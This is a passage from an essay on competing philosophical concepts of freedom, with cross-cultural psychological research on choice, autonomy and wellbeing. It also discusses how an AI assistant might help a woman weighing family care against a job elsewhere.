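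Berlin distrusted the political uses of positive liberty. Once people divide a person into a higher self and a lower one, someone else can claim to speak for the higher self and force her to do what it supposedly wants. The friend isn't forcing anybody, but she is already close to saying that the woman's real self wants to leave.

Philip Pettit and Quentin Skinner revived an older account of freedom, usually called republican, which goes back to Roman ideas about slavery. A slave with a kind master may live for years without interference, but the master can interfere whenever he likes, so the slave has to watch the master's moods. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit calls this power to interfere at will in another person's choices "domination", and he defines freedom as its absence.

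Suppose the parents have put the house in the brother's name. He has never mentioned it, and he would probably never make his sister leave. She is as free as before on Berlin's negative account, but on Pettit's she has lost something, which may show in how carefully she avoids mentioning the nights. Pettit also accepts that some interference doesn't dominate. If the family agrees on a rota and she can reopen the agreement, the rota interferes with her Tuesdays without putting her in anyone's power.

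### MacCallum's formula

MacCallum (1967), in *Negative and Positive Freedom*, argued that "freedom from" and "freedom to" are two parts of every freedom rather than two kinds of it. Any intelligible claim about someone's freedom has the form

x is free from y to do or become z

where x is an agent, y is something that could prevent the agent, such as a barrier or a restriction, and z is an action, a character or a condition of life. Speakers often leave out one of the three because the context supplies it. When Roosevelt spoke of "freedom from hunger", he didn't want to force food on a dieter or a hunger striker. MacCallum takes him to have meant that people should be free from economic and political barriers to getting enough to eat. Even "free beer" is about people, who are free from the usual requirement to pay for it.

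One of his examples is close to the woman's situation. A man called Smith is free to leave the country in the sense that no law forbids it. But he may have promised to stay, his job may keep him there, or he may not be able to afford the ticket. Whether it is misleading to call him free depends on which of these count as limits on his freedom. The woman's mother counts only prohibitions, and there aren't any. The friend also counts the bad nights and the brother who doesn't help.

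MacCallum thought that most philosophical disagreements about freedom were of this sort, about what can take the place of x, y or z. Some writers count an obstacle only if it results from human arrangements. Others reply that if we care about human misery, what matters is whether people could remove the obstacle, and how hard that would be. Nobody arranged the father's illness, so on the stricter view it doesn't make his daughter less free. On the other view it does, if a paid carer or a more helpful brother would enable her to go. The line between the views is less sharp than it looks. We could say that a prisoner in locked chains is unfree because of the chains, or equally because he lacks a key.

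Disagreement about x, the person who is free, is more fundamental. Some philosophers identify the person with a "real" or rational self within her, and treat her impulses as obstacles to it. Others extend the person to include her family or community. MacCallum endorses neither view, and he insists that anyone who holds one should argue for it. But he denies that either changes the meaning of "freedom", just as "to the left of" means the same thing whether we are talking about an apple or its seeds.

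In *A Third Concept of Liberty*, Skinner disputes the belief that one formula must cover all intelligible talk of freedom, which he attributes largely to the influence of MacCallum's article. Non-domination does fit the formula if y can be an unused power, such as the brother's power over the house. A republican could reasonably complain that this hides the main point, since Pettit cares about a person's standing among others in general, and using the formula leads us to examine one choice at a time. Still, an assistant can use the formula to replace the question of whether the woman is free with three questions she can answer, without deciding whether there is a third concept.

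### Three lives

Here is how the formula might apply to a single professional in a city, a member of a household that decides things together, and a nun under vows.

| Life | Who is free | From what | To do or become what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single professional | She alone | Relatives' claims on her time, an employer's or landlord's whims | Choose her work, home and friends, and change them |
| Member of a household | The household, and each person in it | Interference from outside, and any one member's power to decide alone | Settle together how to share money, care and time |
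| Nun | She, as someone who stands by her vow | Property, the demands of a career or marriage, passing inclinations | Become a person who gives her attention to God |

Each of these women could look at another's life and see a lack of freedom. The nun might notice that other people fill the professional's diary, while the professional might notice that the nun can't accept a dinner invitation. Both could be right, because they have in mind different obstacles and different things a person should be free to do.

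MacCallum mentions several reasons for counting a person's family as part of that person. People's families partly make them who they are, they often feel strains on the family as strains on themselves, and they see themselves as having a place in it, with rights and duties. If the local council moved the woman's father into a care home against the wishes of everyone in the house, each of them might say they had lost some freedom, even those whose days had become easier.

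But putting the household in the place of x can hide how one member is treated. If the parents and the brother decide that the woman will do all the nights, the household has got its way, and anyone who looks only at the household will find nothing wrong. We therefore need to apply the formula both to the household and to each person in it. A household passes both tests if it decides together, but only the first if the others decide for her.

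The nun's case raises a different question about how a restriction can make someone freer. MacCallum offers two readings of claims like this. On the straightforward reading, a restriction removes one option and opens another. His example is a small town without pedestrian crossings, where cars always have right of way. The town then introduces crossings and requires pedestrians to use them. Pedestrians can no longer cross wherever they like, but they no longer have to give way to cars when they use a crossing. Similarly, a convent's rule may prevent a nun from travelling but free her from having to earn a living, so that she can pray seven times a day.

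On the other reading, the nun's restriction is only apparent because it keeps her from things she doesn't really want. John Locke similarly said that a fence around a bog hardly deserves to be called confinement. MacCallum thinks people can argue for this, but they need to show that the lost activities are too trivial to count or that nobody could really want them. Neither seems true when a nun wants to visit her dying sister. The straightforward reading describes her better because it includes what she has given up as well as what she has gained.

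He also warns against confusing whether an interference is legitimate with whether it is an interference at all. The nun's vow can be a legitimate limit because she chose it knowingly, but it is still a limit. The same is true of the woman's promise to her parents, if she makes one.

### An abstract goal with local details

Martha Nussbaum offers one way for societies to share an ideal but put it into practice differently. She states the capabilities on her list abstractly and leaves each society to work out what they require through its legislature, courts and public debate. For example, Germany bans antisemitic speech that the United States protects, and she thinks each country's approach to free speech may be right given its history.

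Nussbaum sets a lower limit on this variation by requiring that every individual reach a threshold of every capability, so a society can't make up for one group's lack of freedom with a high average. She also asks societies to secure opportunities rather than make people use them. She doesn't object if someone with plenty of food fasts, but she does object if someone starves because they have nothing to eat. The nun's life is compatible with Nussbaum's view for the same reason, provided the nun could have lived otherwise.

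One item on Nussbaum's list is practical reason, which includes being able to reflect critically on how to plan one's life. Different institutions can serve this purpose. A society of single professionals might secure it by protecting contracts and private savings. In a society of large households, it might matter more that a daughter has a say before her family accepts a marriage or a job on her behalf. By Nussbaum's threshold, the second society hasn't done enough if only the sons have a say.

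Amartya Sen agrees with much of this, but he opposes a single list of capabilities that theorists fix in advance for every society. He argues that which capabilities matter, and how much, depends on the list's purpose and on what people conclude through public discussion. He accepts lists made for particular purposes, and helped design the short one behind the United Nations' Human Development Index.

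Nussbaum replies that freedom in general is too vague a goal. Some freedoms limit others. A rich man's freedom to spend what he likes on election campaigns may reduce everyone else's political influence, and anyone proposing a theory of justice has to decide which of the two to protect. The disagreement is partly about whom to trust. Sen's approach works well where everybody affected can join the discussion, but a daughter who needs permission to leave the house may never get to take part. Nussbaum's list protects her even if nobody in the discussion thinks of her. But it relies on a judgement that her neighbours may not share, and whether that judgement can be neutral is a further question.

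The woman's family could use either approach. They could agree that everyone in the house should get enough rest and have a say, then work out the details together. Or they could discuss it without first agreeing on any minimum. The second approach would be fine for a family whose members listen to one another, but the brother has so far benefited from not discussing it.

### The same norm for different reasons

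People can also agree about what to do while disagreeing about why. John Rawls called this an overlapping consensus, and Taylor (1996) applied his idea to international politics in *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights*. Different religions and civilisations would agree on certain norms of conduct, and each would justify them from its own beliefs. Taylor quotes the Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, who in 1949 was certain that his justification of human rights was the only sound one, but was happy to agree in practice with people who were equally certain of theirs.

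Taylor points out that even naming what people agree on can be difficult. Jack Donnelly proposed "human dignity" as a universal value, but Yasuaki Onuma objected that the term belongs to the same Western philosophy as human rights. Onuma's alternative, the pursuit of spiritual and material well-being, may be too vague. Taylor thinks this doesn't matter much, because people need to agree on norms of conduct but can keep their different deeper values.

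Taylor distinguishes the philosophy behind Western rights from their legal form. The philosophy gives great importance to the individual and to individual consent. The legal form treats a protection as something that belongs to a person. A law against killing protects me, but a legal right to life also gives me a part in enforcing that protection and, in principle, the power to waive it. A country could adopt the legal form without the philosophy, or the other way round. Taylor suspects that both would need some changes.

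His main example, in the full version of the paper, is a group of reform-minded Buddhists in Thailand who supported democracy and human rights. They began from the teaching that each person must take responsibility for their own enlightenment, and from *ahimsa*, or non-violence, which they took to require as little coercion as possible, rather than from the dignity of the individual. This led them to conclusions about freedom that a Western liberal could accept, but also to others, such as condemning greed and the damage it does to nature. The Carnegie Council's *Sources of Human Rights in Asian Cultures* (1996) reports a similar argument from Sulak Sivaraksa, a Thai Buddhist social critic. He says that classical Buddhist texts set out duties rather than rights, but that people can infer the values behind human rights from Buddhist principles such as generosity.

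Taylor uses Thailand to show that the legal form could differ as well. In 1973 and 1992, the Thai king's moral prestige helped to end military violence and restore constitutional government, which courts and charters of rights might have done elsewhere. A republican would worry that protection that depends on a king's goodwill leaves people in the position of the slave with the kind master, and in 2006 the same king endorsed the leaders of a military coup.

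McCargo (2004), a political scientist, thinks that Thailand became more democratic in spite of Buddhism's role there, and that the state has supported an authoritarian form of the religion. This means Taylor was describing one group of Buddhists, and others with an equal claim to the tradition may never join the consensus. It doesn't refute him, because he needed only to show that a Buddhist route to such norms exists.

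Governments can also use cultural difference to justify their policies. According to the Carnegie Council's *Authoritarian Culture and the Struggle for Human Rights in Thailand* (1995), the Thai government borrowed the idea of an "Asian Way" of human rights to defend its friendly relations with the dictatorship in Myanmar. At the workshop where Taylor presented his paper, Donald Emmerson objected that an unforced consensus presupposes a liberal democracy, since people have little room to reach such a consensus in an authoritarian state. The Carnegie Council's report *A Proposal for an "Unforced Consensus"* (1996) adds that participants thought excluding whole social groups from the discussion would defeat the purpose. Taylor advised campaigners for gender equality not to present it as a radical break with the past, because this could provoke a fundamentalist backlash. That may be good tactical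 advice, but the women concerned would have to be patient for everyone else's sake.

People who agree on a norm for different reasons may also apply it differently, as Taylor's remark about waiving rights implies. Suppose the whole family agrees that the brother should help with his father's care. The woman thinks the father has a right to his son's help, while their mother thinks a son simply has a duty to give it. One evening the father tells him to stay at home. If the help is the father's right, he has waived it and the son need not come, but if it is the son's duty, the son still has to. The family didn't notice this difference when they agreed on the rota, and now they need to discuss their reasons. Their agreement can still be worth having, since it may settle what to do on most evenings.

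### If every way of life can count as freedom

A sceptic might say that this much flexibility makes the ideal meaningless, because if the professional, the nun and the obedient daughter are all free in their own ways, it is hard to say who is unfree.

Berlin had a similar worry about colonial peoples who wanted independence even under a harsh local ruler. He feared that if we call every improvement in status that people want an increase in their liberty, the word will become too vague to be useful. He then partly retreated from this view, because the desire for status is close to the desire to be an independent agent. MacCallum thought Berlin had dismissed such people too quickly. But MacCallum also described the history of the idea as a series of attempts by opposing parties to claim a word that everybody likes, which is a good reason for caution. His own formula doesn't prevent such attempts,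 because a cult leader can easily use it to say that his followers are free from worldly distractions to become pure.

The ideal therefore needs some minimum conditions. Four are plausible, though each is harder to state than it looks: a person knows of alternatives, she has a workable way out, she can revise her consent, and nobody dominates her.

The orphan monk fails the test of known alternatives because he can't imagine being a cook, but it is less clear how much a person has to know. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the United States Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about 14. An Amish teenager has seen people living other lives, but may not know enough to picture one as her own. We can't require her to have tried the alternatives, because nobody can try everything and some lives change the people who try them. It seems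 reasonable to require that she be able to describe another life in terms that people who live it would recognise, and to talk to some of them.

The right to leave a community isn't enough if people who leave have nothing to live on. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), a Hutterite colony in Manitoba, whose members owned everything in common, had expelled some members who joined another church. They asked for a share of the property they had spent years helping to build up. The majority of the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that they were entitled to nothing. A dissenting judge thought that people who must leave with nothing are hardly free to change their religion. The colony could reply that common property was the point of the life they had joined, and that it couldn't survive if everyone who left took a share.

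Leaving is comparatively easy for the woman because she has an offer of a well-paid job. Her father can't manage on his own, so if she arranges for a carer he dislikes, he has nowhere to go. An exit condition that protects only people who are able to leave will leave him unprotected.

If **revisable consent** means that a person can withdraw at any moment, then no promise can be an exercise of freedom, and the nun fails the condition at once. That would be strange, because binding herself is part of what she wants to be free to do. Under Catholic canon law, a woman spends at least a year as a novice and at least three years under temporary vows before she can take perpetual ones. If she later wants to leave, she can ask the Church to release her. She has no claim to payment for the years she has worked, although the community is supposed to treat her fairly and charitably. She can therefore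 revise her consent, but only slowly and with some loss. A sensible version of the condition would require that someone who changes her mind can leave within a reasonable time, but would allow her to lose something by breaking her promise.

The nun is again a difficult case when freedom means the absence of domination. She has promised obedience to a superior, and other people decide whether to release her from her vows. On the strictest reading of Pettit, this is enough to make her unfree. But on that reading, a professional whose employer can dismiss her without giving a reason is also unfree, and so perhaps are most tenants. The community's written rules limit what the nun's superior may order, and in a modern state the police won't bring her back if she leaves. If we ask only that nobody have unchecked power to keep her there or to punish her for leaving, she counts as free, while a domestic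 worker whose employer has locked up her passport does not, however kind the employer may be.

So the ideal does rule out the cult that cuts its members off from their families, the colony that makes leaving ruinous, and the household where a daughter is afraid to mention the nights because her brother owns the house. It doesn't settle whether the professional's life is freer than the nun's, and I don't see why it needs to.

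The conditions don't suit all three lives equally, though, because they protect individuals from their groups but don't protect a household from a member who leaves. Someone who thinks of the family as part of herself might think the household should be protected instead. One reply is that people who are free to leave a household can still decide things together, but being part of a family can't make up for not being allowed to leave.

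### Acting for something other than freedom

The anthropologist Saba Mahmood questioned the search for different forms of freedom. In *Politics of Piety* (2005), she described the women's mosque movement in Cairo, where she did fieldwork from 1995 to 1997. Women of various social backgrounds met in mosques to study scripture and teach one another how to live by it. They wanted to become modest, patient and obedient to God, and many of the virtues they cultivated fitted a tradition that gives men authority over women.

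Western scholars often explain such movements by seeing the women as victims who have absorbed their subordination, or by looking for hidden resistance, so that the veil becomes a way of claiming public space. Mahmood argued that both explanations assume that people everywhere want to be free of domination and show agency by acting on this wish. She used "agency" to mean a capacity to act that people acquire through particular disciplines and relationships, including unequal ones. She compared acquiring it to the training of a pianist, who submits to a strict teacher and years of painful practice and becomes able to play in ways she couldn't have otherwise.

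Shyness is one of her examples. Some of the women weren't naturally shy but thought that modesty required it, so they began by acting shyly and expected the feeling to follow. A critic who said they were suppressing their true selves would have misunderstood them, because they didn't think of the self they started with as the true one and were trying to make a better one.

Mahmood also recounts a disagreement close to the woman's situation. Unmarried women in Cairo often face pity and unkind remarks. Sana, a professional who described herself as a secular Muslim, thought a single woman needed self-esteem to cope. Nadia, who belonged to the mosque movement, recommended *sabr*, or bearing hardship without complaint, mainly as something God asks of people rather than as a way to feel better. An assistant that aims to make its users more independent would give advice like Sana's, which Nadia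 would find irrelevant.

We could still put Nadia into MacCallum's formula and say that she is free from impatience to become devout. The sentence is grammatical, but it describes her as seeking freedom, which isn't her goal. The nun's row in the table above may also misdescribe some nuns, who would say that they entered the convent to obey God and weren't thinking about freedom. Mahmood is right about this, so the ideal of freedom is shared only within limits. People can share it without putting it first, and some people don't share it.

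The minimum conditions can still matter even if Mahmood's argument is right. A person who has no interest in freedom can still be worse off if she can't get away from someone who beats her. Mahmood describes a woman called Abir, whose husband objected to her strict observance and religious studies. Abir continued both and defended herself on religious grounds, saying that her duty to God came before his wishes. She wasn't trying to free herself from male authority, but it mattered a great deal to her piety that he couldn't simply lock her in.

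Critics of Mahmood also point out that women in the tradition are expected to be shyer than men, and that her account of those who embrace the virtue reveals little about those who would prefer not to. Mahmood answered that she wanted to understand the women before anyone decided whether to change their lives. The difference between understanding and approval also matters for an assistant, which can help someone like Nadia practise patience without concluding that every unmarried woman needs it.

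### Groups that restrict their own members

These questions are hardest when a group claims the freedom to live by its own rules and those rules limit some of its members. In one well-known case, Julia Martinez, a member of the Santa Clara Pueblo in New Mexico, had married a Navajo man. The Pueblo's rules allowed the children of men who married outsiders to become members, but not the children of women who did. In 1978 the US Supreme Court held that she couldn't use the federal courts to overturn the rule, largely because the Pueblo governs itself.

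Will Kymlicka, who defended rights for minority cultures in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), distinguishes two things a group may ask for. It may want external protections, such as control of its land or the use of its own language, so that the larger society doesn't overwhelm it. Or it may want internal restrictions, which limit its own members' freedom for the sake of tradition or unity. Kymlicka supports many external protections and opposes internal restrictions. He values cultures because they give people a range of meaningful ways to live, and people can't benefit from that range if they aren't allowed to question what they inherit.

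By this standard, the rule that excluded Martinez's children was unjust. But Kymlicka doesn't conclude that a federal court should have struck it down. The United States had taken over the Pueblo's territory without its consent. He thinks outsiders should usually support reformers within such a group rather than impose liberal rules on it, except in cases of gross violations such as slavery. He expects immigrants to conform more to a country's existing laws, because most of them chose to come.

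Susan Moller Okin replied in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997) that Kymlicka's distinction misses most of what happens at home. A group may have no formal rule against educating girls and still expect them to do the housework while their brothers study. No law requires the woman to sit up with her father, so a lawyer wouldn't find an internal restriction in her family. Okin wanted governments to consult women, especially young women, before granting rights to a group, because its usual representatives are older men. She noted that older women sometimes also help enforce the rules.

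In a later essay she added that the right to leave is least useful to those who need it most. The customs that make a girl in a strict community want to leave also make it hard for her to do so. Girls in these communities often get less schooling than boys and marry earlier, and their upbringing may teach them that they would be nobody if they left.

Chandran Kukathas takes nearly the opposite view. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he pictures a free society as a sea of islands, each an association that people may leave. He thinks groups have no special rights, so the state shouldn't support them or protect them from change, but it shouldn't make them liberal either. The essential freedom is to associate with others and to leave. He accepts that people may lose a great deal by leaving, but denies that this makes them unfree to leave. He also fears a state powerful enough to decide what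 counts as a just family or religion. States have often been wrong about this, and their mistakes affect everybody at once. For example, Canada and Australia took indigenous children from their families for much of the twentieth century, supposedly for the children's benefit.

Much of the dispute between Okin and Kukathas is about what counts as an obstacle to freedom, the y in MacCallum's formula. Kukathas counts only what prevents a person from leaving. Okin also counts poverty, lack of schooling and a sense of worthlessness. Kukathas's view is clearer and gives officials fewer excuses to interfere, but it offers little to a girl of 13, who didn't join any association and can't leave one. If freedom is to rest entirely on the freedom to leave, as he wants, then people must actually be able to leave, and for that they need schooling and money to live on. I think Okin is right about this,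 but Kukathas is more convincing about who should act on it. Paying for a hostel, or for a school that any girl may attend, makes leaving easier without giving an official the power to judge each family.

An assistant can do something similar on a small scale. It can't make the brother help, but it can tell the woman what a carer costs and help her put some savings in her own name, without having to decide whether the family is just. That makes it easier for her to leave, or to stay on better terms, because her family will take her more seriously if she is able to leave.

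### Which freedom does the woman care about?

The woman has told the assistant that she wants "a bit of freedom". The assistant could start with the obstacle by asking her to describe the last time she felt unfree. Suppose she mentions the previous Thursday, when she had arranged to see a friend and her brother had half promised to sit with their father. At six o'clock he still hadn't said whether he would come.

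The trouble on Thursday was more that her evening depended on what her brother felt like doing than that she had to stay in. The assistant can check this by changing one thing at a time. Would it have been all right if she had known on Monday that it was her turn to stay in? Would it have been all right if he had come, but only after she begged him? If she says yes to the first and no to the second, she seems to care mostly about not being in his power. A rota that he can't change on his own would then help her more than a flat 200 miles away, though the friend in the new city would take Thursday as a reason to move.

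But she might just as easily say that even a perfect rota would leave her listening for her father's cough. In that case, she may want some time that nobody has a claim on, which she would have in the new city.

The assistant should also find out whom she means by "we". If she says "we haven't decided", it can ask who would have to agree, and whether she has ever said no and had her refusal respected. It can also ask whether she wants to leave the question of moving open or settle it for good, since she might see a promise to stay as a loss of freedom or as a commitment she wants to be free to make.

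The assistant should be ready to drop the word "freedom" altogether. A woman caring for her father may say that she was using the word loosely, and that she really wants to look after him without resenting him. The assistant could then ask what makes the resentment worse and whether she knows anyone who has managed without it. It should still ask what would happen if she refused to look after him for a night, because the answer matters even if she never intends to refuse.

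## Do people in different cultures want freedom, and does it serve them equally?

Philosophers can describe a kind of freedom that suits a convent or a large household, but the people who live there may not want it or benefit from it. Psychologists and survey researchers have studied whether they do, and their results seem contradictory, partly because the studies measure different things. The woman could feel free or unfree whether she decided about the post herself or willingly accepted her family's decision.

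### When somebody else chooses

In 1999, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published two experiments with American children. In the first, seven- to nine-year-olds in San Francisco worked on anagrams. Some chose a pile of puzzles themselves, an experimenter chose for others, and the rest heard that their mothers had chosen. In a talk transcribed by digitalcast.jp, Iyengar said that Anglo-American children solved two and a half times as many anagrams when they chose for themselves. Asian-American children did best when they believed their mothers had chosen, second best when they chose for themselves, and worst when the experimenter chose.

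*What Drives Whom?* (Hernandez and Iyengar, 2001) describes the second experiment, in which ten- and eleven-year-olds played a computer maths game. Some made trivial choices, such as which icon to use as a game piece. Others played with icons supposedly picked by their classmates or by younger children at a rival school. European-American children learned most and were most motivated when they chose for themselves. Asian-American children did best with their classmates' choices, second best with their own, and worst with the rival school's.

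Choosing for themselves helped both groups compared with having an outsider choose, but the groups differed when someone close to them chose. Hernandez and Iyengar explain this with Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama's theory that people in East Asian cultures tend to see themselves as part of a group, and people in Western cultures as separate individuals. If a child's mother is part of how the child sees herself, her mother's choice may not feel like interference.

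### Accepting a choice as one's own

Some psychologists took the experiments as evidence that autonomy matters less in Asian cultures. Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, whose self-determination theory treats autonomy as a universal need, objected that this confuses autonomy with choosing. In their theory, people act autonomously when they endorse what they do. Chirkov and Ryan (2001) distinguish this from independence, which means not relying on others. The woman would be acting autonomously if she willingly relied heavily on her mother's judgement, but not if she refused all advice because she was afraid of seeming childish.

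Chirkov, Ryan and colleagues (2003), in *Differentiating Autonomy From Individualism and Independence*, tested this distinction with 559 people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States. They expected cultural practices to differ between countries, but thought that people with more autonomous reasons for following them would have higher wellbeing everywhere. The results supported this in all four countries and for both sexes. People also had more autonomous reasons for following horizontal practices, which treat others as equals, than vertical ones, which rank people above one another. The study doesn't show that autonomy raises wellbeing, since contented people may simply give more positive reasons for what they do.

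Both sets of results can be right if the Asian-American children had accepted their mothers' choices as their own. Bao and Lam (2008), in *Who Makes the Choice?*, looked for signs of this among children in Hong Kong. If closeness helps a child accept somebody else's choice, choosing for oneself should matter less to a child who feels close to the person choosing. In their first study, children took after-school courses that they or their mothers had picked. In the next two, children solved word puzzles that they had chosen or that their mother or class teacher had supposedly chosen. The table shows how strongly choosing for oneself predicted motivation, where 0 means it made no difference.

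| Study | Close to the person choosing | Average closeness | Distant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 children, courses, mother | −0.09 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| 58 children, puzzles, mother | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| 48 children, puzzles, teacher | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.61 |

"Close" and "distant" here mean one standard deviation above and below the average. The pattern is consistent, but it repeats only half of Iyengar and Lepper's result, because children who felt close to the adult were about equally motivated whether they or the adult chose, rather than more motivated when the adult did. Overall, children preferred their own choices. In the second study, those who chose for themselves rated their motivation at 5.00 out of 6, compared with 4.32 for the others.

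Closeness also didn't protect the children's performance, so a child may be happy to do what her mother picked and still do it less well. Those who chose their own puzzle found about 16 words in the second study and 17 in the third, while the others found about 14 and 13. Bao and Lam detected no difference in this effect between close and distant children.

In both puzzle studies, Bao and Lam assigned one whole school class to each condition, so some of the difference may have come from the classes themselves. They also told children who couldn't choose that earlier students had chosen for themselves, which might have annoyed a child who wouldn't otherwise have minded. But they did deal with another explanation, that close mothers know what their children like. Nobody had actually telephoned the mothers, and the assigned puzzles matched those that children in the other class had picked.

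### How the explanation could fail

Bao and Lam inferred whether the children in these three studies had accepted the adults' choices from how motivated the children were, instead of measuring acceptance. This makes the explanation hard to disprove, because a child who works eagerly on her mother's puzzle is assumed to have accepted the choice, and one who sulks is assumed not to have.

Their fourth study measured autonomy directly. They asked 99 children why they did their schoolwork and combined the answers into an index:

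autonomy = 2 × enjoyment + importance − guilt or pride − 2 × outside pressure

Each term is an average rating from 1 to 6. Higher scores went with greater effort both among children close to their teacher (0.35) and among those who were distant (0.42). The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. This fits the claim that autonomy matters whatever the relationship.

However, the index gives enjoyment twice the weight of importance. Suppose the woman rates the importance of caring for her father at 6 and her enjoyment of it at 2, with 1 for each kind of pressure. She scores 4 + 6 − 1 − 2 = 7. Someone who rates enjoyment at 6 and importance at 2, with the same pressures, scores 12 + 2 − 1 − 2 = 11. The woman has thought about her duty and endorses it, but she gets a lower autonomy score than someone who happens to like the work. Unsurprisingly, children who enjoy school also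 say they try harder.

A better test would repeat Iyengar and Lepper's experiment and ask each child, before the task, whether she agreed with her mother's choice. If Asian-American children who disagreed did as well as those who agreed, endorsement couldn't explain the original result. Similarly, if adults in some culture who resented following family decisions fared as well over the years as those who followed them willingly, that would count against autonomy as a universal need. Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2013), in *Autonomy in Family Decision Making for Chinese Adolescents*, at least distinguish deciding independently from endorsing a decision.

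The wider evidence mostly favours Ryan and Deci. A 2018 meta-analysis by Shi Yu, Chantal Levesque-Bristol and Yukiko Maeda combined 36 samples from the United States and East Asia. It found an average correlation of about 0.46 between autonomy and wellbeing, with no statistically significant difference between the two regions. Pan, Gauvain and Schwartz (2013) cite a study by Rudy and others that also found a positive association among Canadians, Chinese Canadians and Singaporeans. Rudy and colleagues also asked about reasons that people shared with their families. When these shared reasons were more autonomous, wellbeing tended to be higher among the Chinese Canadians and Singaporeans, but not among Canadians of European descent. For some people, then, an autonomous choice may be better described as one made with their family than as one made individually.

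### What choice means to different people

Patall, Cooper and Robinson (2008) observed that most Americans believe choice promotes health and happiness and helps define who they are. Markus and Schwartz (2010) argued that psychologists had wrongly assumed this was true of everyone, because they had mostly studied university-educated Westerners. In their view, people elsewhere, and working-class people in the West, often don't see choosing as a way to express themselves or become free.

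Even within one country, people's responses to losing a choice can differ by class. In one experiment by Alana Snibbe and Markus, people picked a pen and the experimenter then gave some of them a different one. Among participants with university degrees, those given a substitute liked their pen less than those who kept the one they had chosen. Among participants without degrees, the two groups liked their pens about equally. An assistant that assumed everyone minds having a choice taken away would misread many of its users.

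*Let your preference be your guide* (Savani, Markus and Conner, 2008) compared middle-class Indians with North Americans in six studies and found that the North Americans' choices matched their preferences more closely. The predicting assistant infers what people want from what they do, so two refusals would be weaker evidence of the woman's own preferences if she came from a place where people often choose with others in mind.

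Hernandez and Iyengar also cite Joan Miller's research on obligations, in which Americans tended to see helping others as a personal choice, while Hindu Indians tended to see it as a duty that comes with a person's position and that others may enforce. To someone who sees helping as a duty, "Do you choose to look after your father?" is an odd question. A "no" could mean that her family forces her to, or that she has never thought of it as optional and wouldn't want it to be.

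Offering a choice can also mean different things in different cultures. Iyengar describes trying to order green tea with sugar in Japan, where the staff wouldn't let her have it. Zuckerman (2010), in *TEDGlobal Sheena Iyengar and the paradox of choice*, reports her explanation that they thought it was their job to correct a customer's mistake and save her from embarrassment. The refusal was paternalistic by her standards, but the staff saw it as considerate.

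Markus and Schwartz's argument undermines any measure of freedom that counts only choices made alone. It doesn't refute the claim about autonomy, because people can endorse a duty they never chose. They also warned that too many options can leave people paralysed or depressed, but the evidence for this is weaker. A 2010 meta-analysis of 50 experiments on "choice overload" found an average effect close to zero, with large differences between experiments.

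### Comparing whole countries

The experiments involve small groups and minor decisions. In 2011, Ronald Fischer and Diana Boer combined surveys of 420,599 people in 63 countries to see whether freedom goes with better lives on a larger scale. They tested whether a country's wealth or its individualism better predicted its average levels of anxiety, burnout and poor psychological health. Individualism was the more consistent predictor. Once they took it into account, wealth seemed to matter mainly because richer countries tend to be more individualistic.

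The World Values Survey, which has interviewed people around the world since 1981, asks about freedom more directly. People rate how much free choice and control they have over how their lives turn out, from 1 to 10. From these data, Ronald Inglehart and colleagues reported in 2008 that happiness had risen in 45 of the 52 countries with long enough records, and argued that a growing sense of free choice was a major reason. Paolo Verme found in 2009 that answers to this question predicted life satisfaction better than income, health, employment, marriage or religion did, both between countries and within them.

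These results suggest that in very different places, people who feel free tend to be more satisfied with their lives. They are weaker evidence that freedom causes satisfaction, since people who are satisfied with their lives may take more credit for them. Verme also thought the question partly measured whether people believe effort or fate determines what happens to them.

In Fischer and Boer's analysis, individualism is a property of countries, not of people, so their result may not conflict with the studies of children. An individualistic country may also have working courts, pensions and affordable home care. A woman there could be less anxious because a nurse comes at night, even if she cares about her family as much as anyone else does.

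### Do the numbers mean the same thing everywhere?

The World Values Survey question combines choice with control. The woman is free to take the post but can't control her father's illness, so her answer depends on which she has in mind. A translation may emphasise one more than the other. Researchers usually have a second person translate the question back into the original language, as Bao and Lam did with their questionnaires. This catches wrong words, but a word can translate back correctly and still suggest independence to one reader and selfishness to another.

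People also use answer scales differently. A 1995 comparison of secondary-school students found that those in Japan and Taiwan chose the midpoint more often than North Americans did, while Americans chose the ends more often. Suppose that a person's answer depends on how free she feels in this way:

answer = a + b × felt freedom

In one country a = 0 and b = 1, so people report exactly what they feel. In the other, a = 2.75 and b = 0.5, so people's answers lie halfway between what they feel and the middle of the scale. If everyone in both countries feels a freedom level of 8, the averages will be 8 and 6.75, and the second country will seem less free. If everyone feels a level of 3, the averages will be 3 and 4.25, and the second country will seem freer.

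Comparisons within a country are safer, because a and b don't affect a correlation as long as everyone there shares them. But if some people give high numbers to everything, they will report both more freedom and more satisfaction, and the two will seem more closely related than they are. Researchers can test for some of these problems when several questions measure the same thing, but they can't run the usual tests on a single question about felt freedom.

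People may also compare themselves with their neighbours. If the woman's friends all live with their parents and need permission to travel, she may give herself an 8. If she then moves to a city full of single professionals, she may give herself a 5 without having lost anything.

Even perfectly accurate national averages can mislead an adviser. In 1950, W. S. Robinson used the 1930 American census to show that states with more immigrants had lower rates of illiteracy, with a correlation of about −0.53. Among individuals, immigrants were slightly more likely to be illiterate (a correlation of about 0.12), but they had settled in states where literacy was high. In the same way, people in individualistic countries could be less anxious on average even if becoming more individualistic would make the woman being advised miserable.

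### What people ask of AI

People who want different things from a decision may also want different things from an assistant that helps with it. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 answers from PRISM, a survey of people's views and conversations with chatbots. Participants had written a few sentences about how an AI should behave. One researcher coded all the answers with a list of values adapted from Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, marking each value as wanted, mixed or unwanted. A language model coded the same answers, and a second person independently coded a tenth of them.

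The two human coders agreed only moderately, with a κ of 0.49. This statistic measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for complete agreement. For a value that half of all participants mention, a κ of about 0.5 means the coders agree on three answers in four. The first coder had seen the model's results before finishing her own coding, so her agreement with the second coder is the better check.

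Truthfulness was the most common wish, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. But participants disagreed about what truthfulness required. Some wanted every side of an argument so they could make up their own minds, some wanted reputable sources or expert consensus, and some wanted unpopular claims they thought others were suppressing. An assistant couldn't satisfy all of them with the same answer about a disputed medical treatment, for example.

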